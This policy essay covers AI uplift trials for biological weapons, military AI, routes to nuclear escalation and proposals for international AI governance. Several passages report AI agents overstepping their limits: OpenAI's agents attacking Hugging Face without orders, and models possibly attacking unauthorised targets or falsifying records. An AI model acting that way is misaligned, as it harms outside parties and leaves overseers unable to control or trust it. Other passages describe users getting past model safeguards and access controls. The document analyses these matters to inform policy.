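Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other tools. Researchers usually measure it by comparing two groups, because a person who repeats a task has already learned from the first attempt. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may use AI. A model's correct explanation adds no uplift if the other group can easily find the same information online.

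Researchers have measured performance at solving biology problems on a computer, writing attack plans for experts to grade, and doing low-risk laboratory work that needs similar skills. A gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the others. The main trials recruited novices, so they provide little evidence about how much AI would help a trained scientist.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The largest gains came on tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices who used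 them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. Although the models had safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. But only ten people, none with a scientific background, worked on the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions.

Plans are closer to a real attack than test questions are. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested a frontier model before its release. They recruited 527 people with limited training and assigned 139 of them to biology. One group planned with AI, another planned with only the internet, and a third planned without AI and then used AI to revise its plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

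Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. They found no material uplift in biology, and only radiological weapons met the standard. A small but real gain would fail it. Experts also rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are predictions.

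An earlier RAND study, which Gupta and colleagues summarise, also found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without AI, but it had only 15 teams and used models from summer 2023. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials in 2025 found that AI notably helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. Those results contributed to Anthropic's decision, which it called precautionary, to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

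*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practical skill. It describes a trial by the research group Active Site in summer 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models without safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

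This null result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit or none, and make a very large one unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025.

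A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had results in the same direction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a routine task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The groups were too small to rule out chance, and staff helped people who got stuck.

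| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Routine laboratory task | 3 of 5 finished at first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times more accurate |
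| Gupta and colleagues | 139 in biology | Written attack plans | No material uplift in biology |

A later analysis suggests that the Active Site result is already going out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on one task whose first step, choosing materials, could be done entirely on a computer. The original trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them (about 21%) completed the task, so poor practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, which puts the completion rate among them at 41%.

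That figure may overstate novices' ability, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most able in the laboratory. Still, if all 60 people who reached this step had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but only a new laboratory trial can test that prediction.

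### The boundary in the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have already agreed on a boundary for biological weapons that depends on purpose rather than on whether the work is civilian or military. States that join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of kinds or in amounts that they cannot justify by a protective or other peaceful purpose. They also promise not to build weapons or delivery equipment for using such agents to do harm.

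The promise binds every part of the state, much as the purpose test for chemical weapons does. An army laboratory may keep a small amount of a dangerous germ to test a vaccine, but even a health ministry may not stockpile it for an attack. Each state must also prohibit and prevent such weapons work by anyone on its territory, so national law applies the ban to private groups and individuals.

The convention defines what is forbidden, but it has no inspections to detect violations and relies on voluntary exchanges of information. Wasil and colleagues recount that it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme, which defectors later exposed. Much of that programme operated inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines. Inspectors would have missed this work if they had visited only military sites or accepted Biopreparat's civilian label.

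The Biological Weapons Convention does not regulate AI models. It forbids governments from using a model to make biological weapons, but it does not require anyone to test the model or restrict access to it. An AI rule could cover both civilian and military bodies, as the convention does, but it would need its own way of checking compliance.

### A student and a biodefence laboratory

Suppose a student who wants to cause an epidemic subscribes to a public chatbot and spends months asking it for help. A rule for civilian AI covers this case well because it can require the developer to test the model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, block harmful requests and watch for users who keep making them. A rule limited to military AI would not apply, because a company built the model for the public and no soldier is involved.

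A military biodefence laboratory might run a version of the same model without safeguards, and with good reason, because its scientists need answers to questions that a public chatbot should refuse. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for secure access to the best AI systems and secure facilities for testing their most sensitive capabilities. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve the detection of such weapons and the response to them, but also to make more sophisticated weapons possible.

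| Rule | Student with a public model | Military laboratory with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI only | Covers the developer and the product | Covers the original public model, but not the laboratory's version or its use |
| Military AI only | Misses the case | Covers the laboratory's version and its use |
| Biological Weapons Convention | State must prohibit and prevent the weapon | Forbids weapons work and allows protective work, without inspections |

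A civilian-only rule therefore covers the version that refuses dangerous requests but not the one that answers them. It would also cover a civilian health agency that did the same protective research with the same model.

The laboratory could cause a disaster even if nobody orders it to make a weapon. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) warns that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability and that AI-enabled research is expanding. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that policymakers have historically underrated the danger from routine work by well-meaning scientists. Someone could also steal the unprotected model, or an employee could misuse it. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, although he died before any trial.

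The laboratory can still use its own model instead of the public chatbot, but that model needs different controls, such as vetted users, a secure network, records of what people ask and outside reviewers with security clearance. A military exemption does not require any of these controls.

If governments could regulate only one of the two cases, the student using a public model would be the better choice. Far more people can use a public model than work in biodefence laboratories. CNAS judged in 2024 that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, but noted that terrorists and lone attackers have repeatedly tried to use them. These are reasons to put civilian rules first, but not to leave the laboratory unregulated permanently.

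Real users can be much harder to classify than these two. In 2026 Anthropic banned accounts linked to five cases of researchers using Claude for biology that could also have helped a weapons programme, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one case, a scientist asked for help with a grant application for experiments on a virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists evaded regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their work.

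Anthropic did not name the users' institutions or countries, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do. A rule that depended on whether the users worked for an army would have required Anthropic to discover facts they were hiding, but the company could see what they asked the model to do.

### Different measures for states and lone attackers

One argument for separate rules is that states and private attackers respond to different pressures. In an August 2026 report on attacks at least about ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic, RAND researchers sorted attackers into six types, from individuals with few resources to states whose science rivals America's, and argued for different measures against different types. According to ScholarPeer's summary, *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a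 lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state, which other governments have to deter instead. Groups driven by ideology are hard to deter but easier to disrupt.

This is right about enforcement, because a filter on a public chatbot will not stop a government that can train its own model or obtain one without filters. But the RAND distinction depends on an attacker's resources and motives, not on whether the attacker is military. A rich private group is civilian but, like a state programme, hard to block. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, AI and other advances are giving new actors capabilities that only state programmes once had.

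Both responses also depend on the same tests of what models can do in biology. The RAND plan combines measures on information, materials, detection and deterrence. ScholarPeer notes that several of the plan's nine defences become weaker if the United States acts alone.

### Whether skill and materials matter more

Sceptics doubt that a lack of information is what stops attackers. A person may have perfect instructions and still lack the materials, equipment or practical skill to follow them. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. Quite a few scientists consider current safeguards sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*.

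*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, replies that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard, because misuse may require only basic skills. The notebook analysis partly supports this, since it traced many failures to bad advice. The objection about materials is harder to dismiss, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and a stock of materials, so its trial did not test whether novices could have obtained them. Even Steph Guerra, the lead author of the RAND report, told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

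If the sceptics are right, governments should put more effort into controlling materials and less into filtering what a student can read. But their argument also makes the military exemption harder to defend. A state biodefence laboratory already has trained staff, equipment and legal access to dangerous germs, so missing knowledge may be one of the few barriers left. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that how much AI helps may depend on what users already know, and that specialists in neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Trained scientists can also recognise bad advice that would mislead a novice.

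Experts may also need less help than novices, and the novice trials cannot show which effect is larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that its 2025 models were well below being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so the company aimed most of its safeguards at novices. It contrasts those models with today's more capable ones. Measuring how much current models help experts would require trials with trained scientists. The biodefence laboratories that a civilian-only rule exempts are among those best placed to run such trials safely.

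## Risks that do depend on military use

Some dangers exist only because armed forces use AI. Two navies might misread each other's machines and start shooting, or a faulty warning system might falsely alert a president to a nuclear attack. These cases are the best argument that military AI is a distinct problem. By contrast, an engineered virus does the same damage whether a soldier or a civilian releases it, and a misaligned model can misbehave in any organisation that runs it.

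### Why armed forces adopt AI faster

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, because most organisations are cautious and changing how they work is expensive. They make an exception for armed forces. Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, tries to explain that exception in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026). He argues that the checks that slow down a company are weak or missing in an army.

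Military use lacks one check on AI adoption, the freedom to wait. A hospital that delays buying AI for a year loses little, but an army that does so may fall behind an enemy. The Pentagon's AI strategy states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" there may mean coordination between offices rather than the behaviour of models, but either way the strategy puts speed first. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

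When military AI fails, much of the harm also falls on taxpayers, soldiers or civilians near the target rather than on the armed force that chose to use it, whereas a firm whose hiring software discriminates may have to pay damages. A programme called Test in Ukraine lets foreign arms makers try out products in combat, and its organisers advertise that they don't have to wait months for a testing permit.

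Finally, secrecy makes errors harder to find. A judge can notice when a chatbot invents a legal case, but outsiders may never learn what a military targeting system got wrong. Governments can also use secrecy laws and limits on their liability to keep such errors out of court.

Sullivan's most distinctive point is that military software can increase civilian harm even when it works as intended. Israel's Lavender and Habsora systems helped its forces raise the number of targets they identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. The law of war permits an attack if the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and commanders judge each strike separately. If each lawful strike killed one civilian on average, 50 strikes would kill 50 civilians. Striking every target found in 30 days at the faster rate would kill 3,000, without any strike breaking the law.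 Testing the model would not reveal this problem, because the model has no fault. Only a rule about military use, such as a limit on cumulative harm, could address it.

The contrast with civilian AI is weaker than Sullivan suggests, because he compares armies with cautious buyers such as hospitals. The companies that build frontier models also race one another, and outsiders can be harmed, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that the heads of these companies make individual decisions to release models that could harm millions of people, though the harm comes later, when others misuse the models. But companies are still more accountable than armed forces to customers, courts and regulators.

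### Drone swarms and the million-death threshold

Sullivan gives reasons to expect frequent harm from military AI, but not necessarily catastrophic harm. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several world regions within a period of minutes to several years. They doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will reach that threshold soon.

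A major power could easily afford enough small killer drones to kill a million people, so cost is not the main obstacle to such an attack. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthony Aguirre that each drone could cost as little as $100. If half the drones succeeded, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $20 million, or $40 million if delivery doubled the cost. By comparison, a single Minuteman III nuclear missile costs $48.5 million with its warheads. On the same assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and cost $400 million, including delivery.

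Supply looked like a bigger obstacle. A 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of military attack drones at only 2,000 over the following decade. But consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, so Maas and colleagues accept that an attack on this scale could become possible if the whole commercial industry switched to making weapons. These figures predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which led both sides to produce very large numbers of drones, so the supply argument is weaker now.

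Their other reasons have held up better. States that want to kill on this scale already have more destructive weapons, and terrorists would struggle to prepare such an attack unnoticed. Maas and colleagues leave open some worse possibilities, including drones that spread chemical or biological agents and swarms that a government uses for genocide.

### Six routes to nuclear escalation

Nuclear war could easily pass the million-death threshold. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries. Smoke from burning cities could also cause famine far away, though scientists disagree about how severe it would be.

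Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make such a war more likely. Most involve nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, weapons and people governments rely on to order a nuclear strike or prevent an unauthorised one. The table also shows whether each route could begin outside the armed forces.

| Route | How it could lead to nuclear war | Could it begin with civilians? |
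|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | AI authorises a launch or chooses targets in response to a false alarm | No |
| Pressure on leaders | AI speeds up a conflict, so leaders decide in haste | Unlikely |
| Supporting systems | AI fails in a power grid or an intelligence system that nuclear forces depend on | Yes, if a civilian company runs the grid |
| False information | Fabricated evidence misleads leaders or the public during a crisis | Yes |
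| Cyberattacks | Hackers use AI to disrupt nuclear command, or a government mistakes another intrusion for such an attack | Yes |
| Fear of a first strike | AI helps one side track the other's nuclear submarines, so one of them is tempted to strike first | Unlikely |

The first route, automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, is the most familiar, but Maas and colleagues found that few governments seem to want it. The Soviet Union did build a system called Perimeter that came close. Once switched on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles with only a few people involved if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.

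Some of these risks don't require working AI. A government that wrongly believes its rival's AI can find all its submarines may feel pressure to use its missiles before it loses them.

The cyberattack route has become more plausible since 2023, when Maas and colleagues found no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. Anthropic's later contract with the Pentagon allowed Claude to support offensive cyber operations, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders. If agents did the same to a military network during a crisis, the victim might reasonably blame an enemy, and a civilian company's misaligned AI could then contribute to a nuclear war.

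Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of any of these routes, partly because no full-scale nuclear war has happened. Half of them could begin with a civilian company or user. Rules that applied only to armed forces would help governments respond more carefully to a false alarm or a cyberattack, but would do little to stop civilians from causing one.

### A crisis in four phases

Nuclear use would probably follow a smaller clash, so it matters how such a clash could start and spread. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, written for a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases:

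1. **Initiation:** an AI system fails, or a government uses one in a dangerous or provocative way.
2. **Action:** a military machine does something that the other side can see.
3. **Effect:** people die, or the action damages property, military forces or the environment.
4. **Response:** the harmed country limits the damage, fights back or retaliates.

Suppose the model in a naval drone mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker. The drone sinks the boat and kills its crew. The boat's country retaliates with its own AI-guided weapons, which may also fail and provoke further retaliation.

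A good test before delivery might have caught the model's mistake. But whether a human had to approve the shot, how quickly the two navies could talk, and whether the second country waited before retaliating would still have depended on military rules and agreements between the two governments.

Melanie Sisson, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, wants governments to agree on which crises to prevent first. The usual method is to multiply the probability of each crisis by its severity, but she finds no accepted way to estimate the probability. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee or start with the systems closest to military use. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, suggests starting with mature systems while watching less mature ones, which can suddenly become usable.

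Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, points out that inspectors would struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI, and to tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not. Several of his proposals therefore need little inspection. The United States and China could warn each other about exercises with AI-enabled weapons, agree on how to communicate when a machine does something unintended, and require a human to authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime.

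Kahl wants the two governments to take these measures and to cooperate "in parallel" on frontier models, both on loss of control and on keeping terrorists from using the models to make biological and other weapons.

### Pledges to keep humans in charge

The United States and China have made some progress on human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. In September 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

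Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement goes beyond nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

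A joint declaration that China, Russia and the United States issued the same day does not mention AI. In the text, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and President Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

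Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that governments have readily disavowed letting AI launch nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing it. Older agreements are also weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

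Even if these pledges were binding, they would mainly address automated decisions, only one of the six routes to nuclear war. They would not rule out a leader acting on fabricated evidence, because a human would still be making the decision. The word "major" also excludes small clashes that could grow into a crisis, such as the sinking of a fishing boat. The word "involved" may mean very little. Sun warns that in many systems humans only give formal approval, and human involvement did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab. Kahl suggests a further pledge that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command, which would address part of the cyberattack route.

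Still, narrow promises about military use may be easier to obtain than general rules. Perry World House considers the combination of AI and nuclear weapons one of the more promising areas for new agreements. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This is a good reason to negotiate military AI separately, but governments can do so without exempting armed forces from rules on models.

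### A separate regime, an exemption or both sets of rules

Supporters of a separate regime argue that military AI needs different law, experts and institutions. Civilian regulators check whether a product might injure people, which a weapon is designed to do. The law of war requires judging whether a target is military and whether the harm to civilians is excessive. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) argues that current AI lacks the contextual understanding and ethical judgment these decisions require. A medical device inspector would not know how to assess whether a system can make them, and might lack the clearance to see the evidence.

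Military regulators would need new technical expertise too. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* argues that rules for older autonomous weapons do not suit modern AI, which is harder to interpret, can change its behaviour in response to new inputs and may perform worse over time. Some specialist institutions already exist. In 2023 the Dutch foreign ministry launched GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI, which published its guidance in *Responsible by Design* (2025). But the Global Challenges Foundation finds that military governance remains fragmented and lacks a shared framework for assessing risk. Exempting armed forces from civilian rules may therefore leave them with no equivalent rules.

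A separate military regime would also have to cover development. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) and the UN's 2024 resolution on military AI both cover the whole life cycle, and Sullivan wants the law of war to influence design choices as well as strikes. When a system contains a commercial model, military regulators would have to examine the same training that civilian rules already cover. They could repeat the civilian tests or use the existing results, but they would have no reason to leave the tests out.

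Sullivan's evidence weighs against a full exemption for military AI, which a government might prefer because safety rules could slow its armed forces while a rival moves ahead. If rivalry leads an army to adopt unreliable AI and secrecy hides the failures, a test before delivery is one of the few checks left. Sullivan also says civilian frameworks "may be insufficient" for military AI, which is a reason to add rules rather than remove them.

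Perry World House has a better argument against relying on rules for models. It argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on organisations than on any one model's abilities. That is true of a hasty decision to retaliate, or of thousands of individually lawful strikes. It is less true of an agent that attacks the wrong network, because the agent's tendencies matter as well as the organisation's controls.

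A workable compromise would depend on what each rule requires. Armed forces have a good case for exemption from some limits on what users may request, but a poor one for exemption from tests of whether a model stays within its orders. Requiring a model to refuse to write attack software makes sense for a public chatbot but not for a military cyber unit, which has lawful reasons to request such software. Testing whether the model attacks unauthorised targets or falsifies its records is useful in both cases. The cyber unit may need this test more, because its commander wants the model to attack one network and leave all others alone.

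Officials with security clearance could run the military tests, so civilian and military systems could share a standard without sharing inspectors. Perry World House notes that the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so rival governments can cite them in an agreement more easily than anything from a classified programme. But if defence ministries ran the whole system alone, they would be checking themselves under the pressures that Sullivan describes. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that governments, armed forces and companies should not set the rules without civil society. Civil society groups could help write a public standard without seeing the test results for a particular weapon.

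Delay remains a serious objection, since a country under attack may be unable to wait for tests. A temporary waiver could let it use a system before testing if a named official approved the waiver and the tests followed by a fixed date. A permanent exemption would also cover systems bought in peacetime, when armed forces have time to test them.

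## The case for regulating civilian AI first

Rules for military AI would take years to negotiate, and companies release new frontier models every few months. Trager and colleagues argued in 2023 that governments should therefore start with civilian AI. They did not think military AI was safer. They wrote that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, that rivalry between armies can be fiercer than competition between firms, and that states lagging in a race may have the strongest incentive to neglect safety. They gave three reasons for starting with civilian AI anyway:

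1. Private companies lead the development of frontier AI, so its serious risks will probably appear there first.
2. Governments can regulate parts of civilian AI now.
3. Arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian rules should not have to wait for it.

They also expected civilian standards to shape military ones eventually.

### The proposed International AI Organization

Under the proposal, an International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. National regulators would oversee AI companies, so a country with a leading AI industry would not have to show foreign inspectors its companies' secrets. A small country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

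Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards. Each certified country would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would have to account for every such chip they bought.

Members would enforce the standards by refusing to import products made with AI from uncertified countries and refusing to sell those countries AI chips. They could also require a country to write these bans into its own law before it can be certified. Punishment would then be automatic, and a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing it. Usually, governments have to agree to punish a state that breaks a treaty, and each is tempted to leave the job to others.

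Aviation already works partly like this, since American officials can bar a country's airlines if its oversight falls below the international standard. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain some of the improvement. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although they acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

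### Who leads development in 2026

To support their first reason, Trager and colleagues compared government and company spending on AI. In 2022, the US government invested about $3 billion, while American firms invested about $47 billion, roughly 16 times as much.

The gap has probably widened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. It puts public contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion for the 12 years from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Private investment in 2025 was about 168 times that average. The ratio for 2025 alone may be much lower, because the average doesn't reflect recent growth and contracts and grants exclude work that agencies do themselves.

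Military spending could narrow the gap with private AI investment. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Working Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request equals about a fifth of private AI investment in 2025. But only $1 billion of it was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), and much of the money would not go to AI. An official quoted by DefenseScoop said a similar sum, $53.6 billion, was for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics.

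Companies also still build most frontier models. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable ones in 2025, according to Pintardays' *Stanford HAI releases the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a blog summary of the Stanford report. The division between industry and government is less clear in China, where Stanford HAI counts 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers, about twice as many as in North America. That count doesn't reflect how powerful the machines are, and private clusters hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

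The private lead may not last. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, warn that states may try to close the gap once they recognise it. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI that its backers compare to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which runs it, also maintains America's nuclear warheads. If the department trained a frontier model under the programme, its lawyers could plausibly call it either civilian or military.

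For now, then, the first reason is at least as strong as it was in 2023.

### Whether civilian rules are feasible

The second reason has held up within countries but not between them. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the next month California passed a law requiring large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, though in December President Trump signed an order to curb state AI laws. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on AI that 60 countries supported.

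Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones for the new organisation, and governments to agree on its structure within six months. They had a precedent in the Chicago Convention on aviation, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944. Governments have since held AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France without creating a similar organisation. The UN's new panel and dialogue cover only non-military AI, but they cannot certify anyone.

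Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few willing states could start the process with only "a very partial international consensus", because the trade bans would press other countries to join. That pressure would work well against a small country that wants to sell to Europe but badly against the United States, because members would have to give up most of the best AI models and many goods that companies make with them. Without the United States, members would also control few of the advanced chips they were supposed to withhold.

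AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) supports the general approach. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that standards bodies like the one for aviation suit it better than nuclear-style controls. However, it argues that governments may be unable to control chips as they control uranium, since smugglers already move them and rival manufacturers will catch up. If so, the proposal's export bans would weaken over time, and it would have to rely mostly on its import bans.

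### What the record of arms control shows

The best support for the third reason comes from a later paper that Trager co-wrote. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century. They found no clear case in which major powers had agreed to limit their development of an important military technology unless they had a substitute for it. Three treaties look like exceptions:

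| Treaty | What it restricted | Why they do not count it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons | Nuclear weapons were a better substitute, and the treaty had no inspections |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Placing nuclear weapons in orbit | It limited deployment rather than development, and few experts thought such weapons useful |
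| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Deploying defences against missiles | The defences did not work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked viable |

Smaller states have accepted strict limits on nuclear weapons, but many of them rely on a major power for protection, which the major powers themselves cannot do. Recent history is also discouraging, because the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for negotiating disarmament treaties, has not produced one for more than 25 years.

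*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more hopeful and treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as strong precedents for binding AI rules with inspections. The chemical treaty is the better example because it binds the major powers too. Emery-Xu and colleagues could answer that those powers had other weapons to use instead. But their test is weak here, since with hindsight one can find a substitute for almost any weapon that states agreed to give up. Still, frontier AI has no obvious substitute, so the record gives little reason to expect a quick military agreement.

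The same record is a problem for ambitious civilian rules. A frontier model is useful to an army no matter who trains it, so a rule that stopped American companies from building more capable models would also deny those models to the Pentagon. A major power would probably resist such a rule as it would an arms treaty. Licensing and safety tests are easier to accept because they let development continue.

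Companies are easier to control than states. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states often break treaties, while even countries that lag in technology can fine a multinational billions of dollars. But they write that civilian rules "would not stop AI races in the military domain".

### The case against any AI arms control

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the United States should not attempt AI arms control agreements at all. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies.

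Critics of an AI treaty argue that it would bind only one side. American law would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in foundation models and the chips to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles without serious consequences because other governments lacked the will to enforce it, and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance during the Cold War.

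They also doubt that anyone could verify an AI treaty. On a single day the same model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins, and an inspector would find nothing to count. (According to a footnote, Claude wrote most of this part of the article and the two authors edited it.) This is a good argument against checking how people use a model, but a weaker one against checking the size of a training run, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

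Another example from Trager and colleagues is a warning for civilian regimes. Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, spread nuclear technology for peaceful use, but some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Trager and colleagues likewise want an international body to share safe AI technology with countries that lack it. They try to limit leaks by having national regulators inspect the leading companies, but they accept that the international body might need some secret knowledge to write good standards.

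Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, software, cloud services and talent, and to develop AI as quickly as possible, rather than pursue a treaty. Their own evidence shows that these restrictions are also hard to enforce. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and at least 11 Chinese entities have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Their plan also consists largely of rules for civilian companies, so they object to agreements with China rather than to civilian regulation itself.

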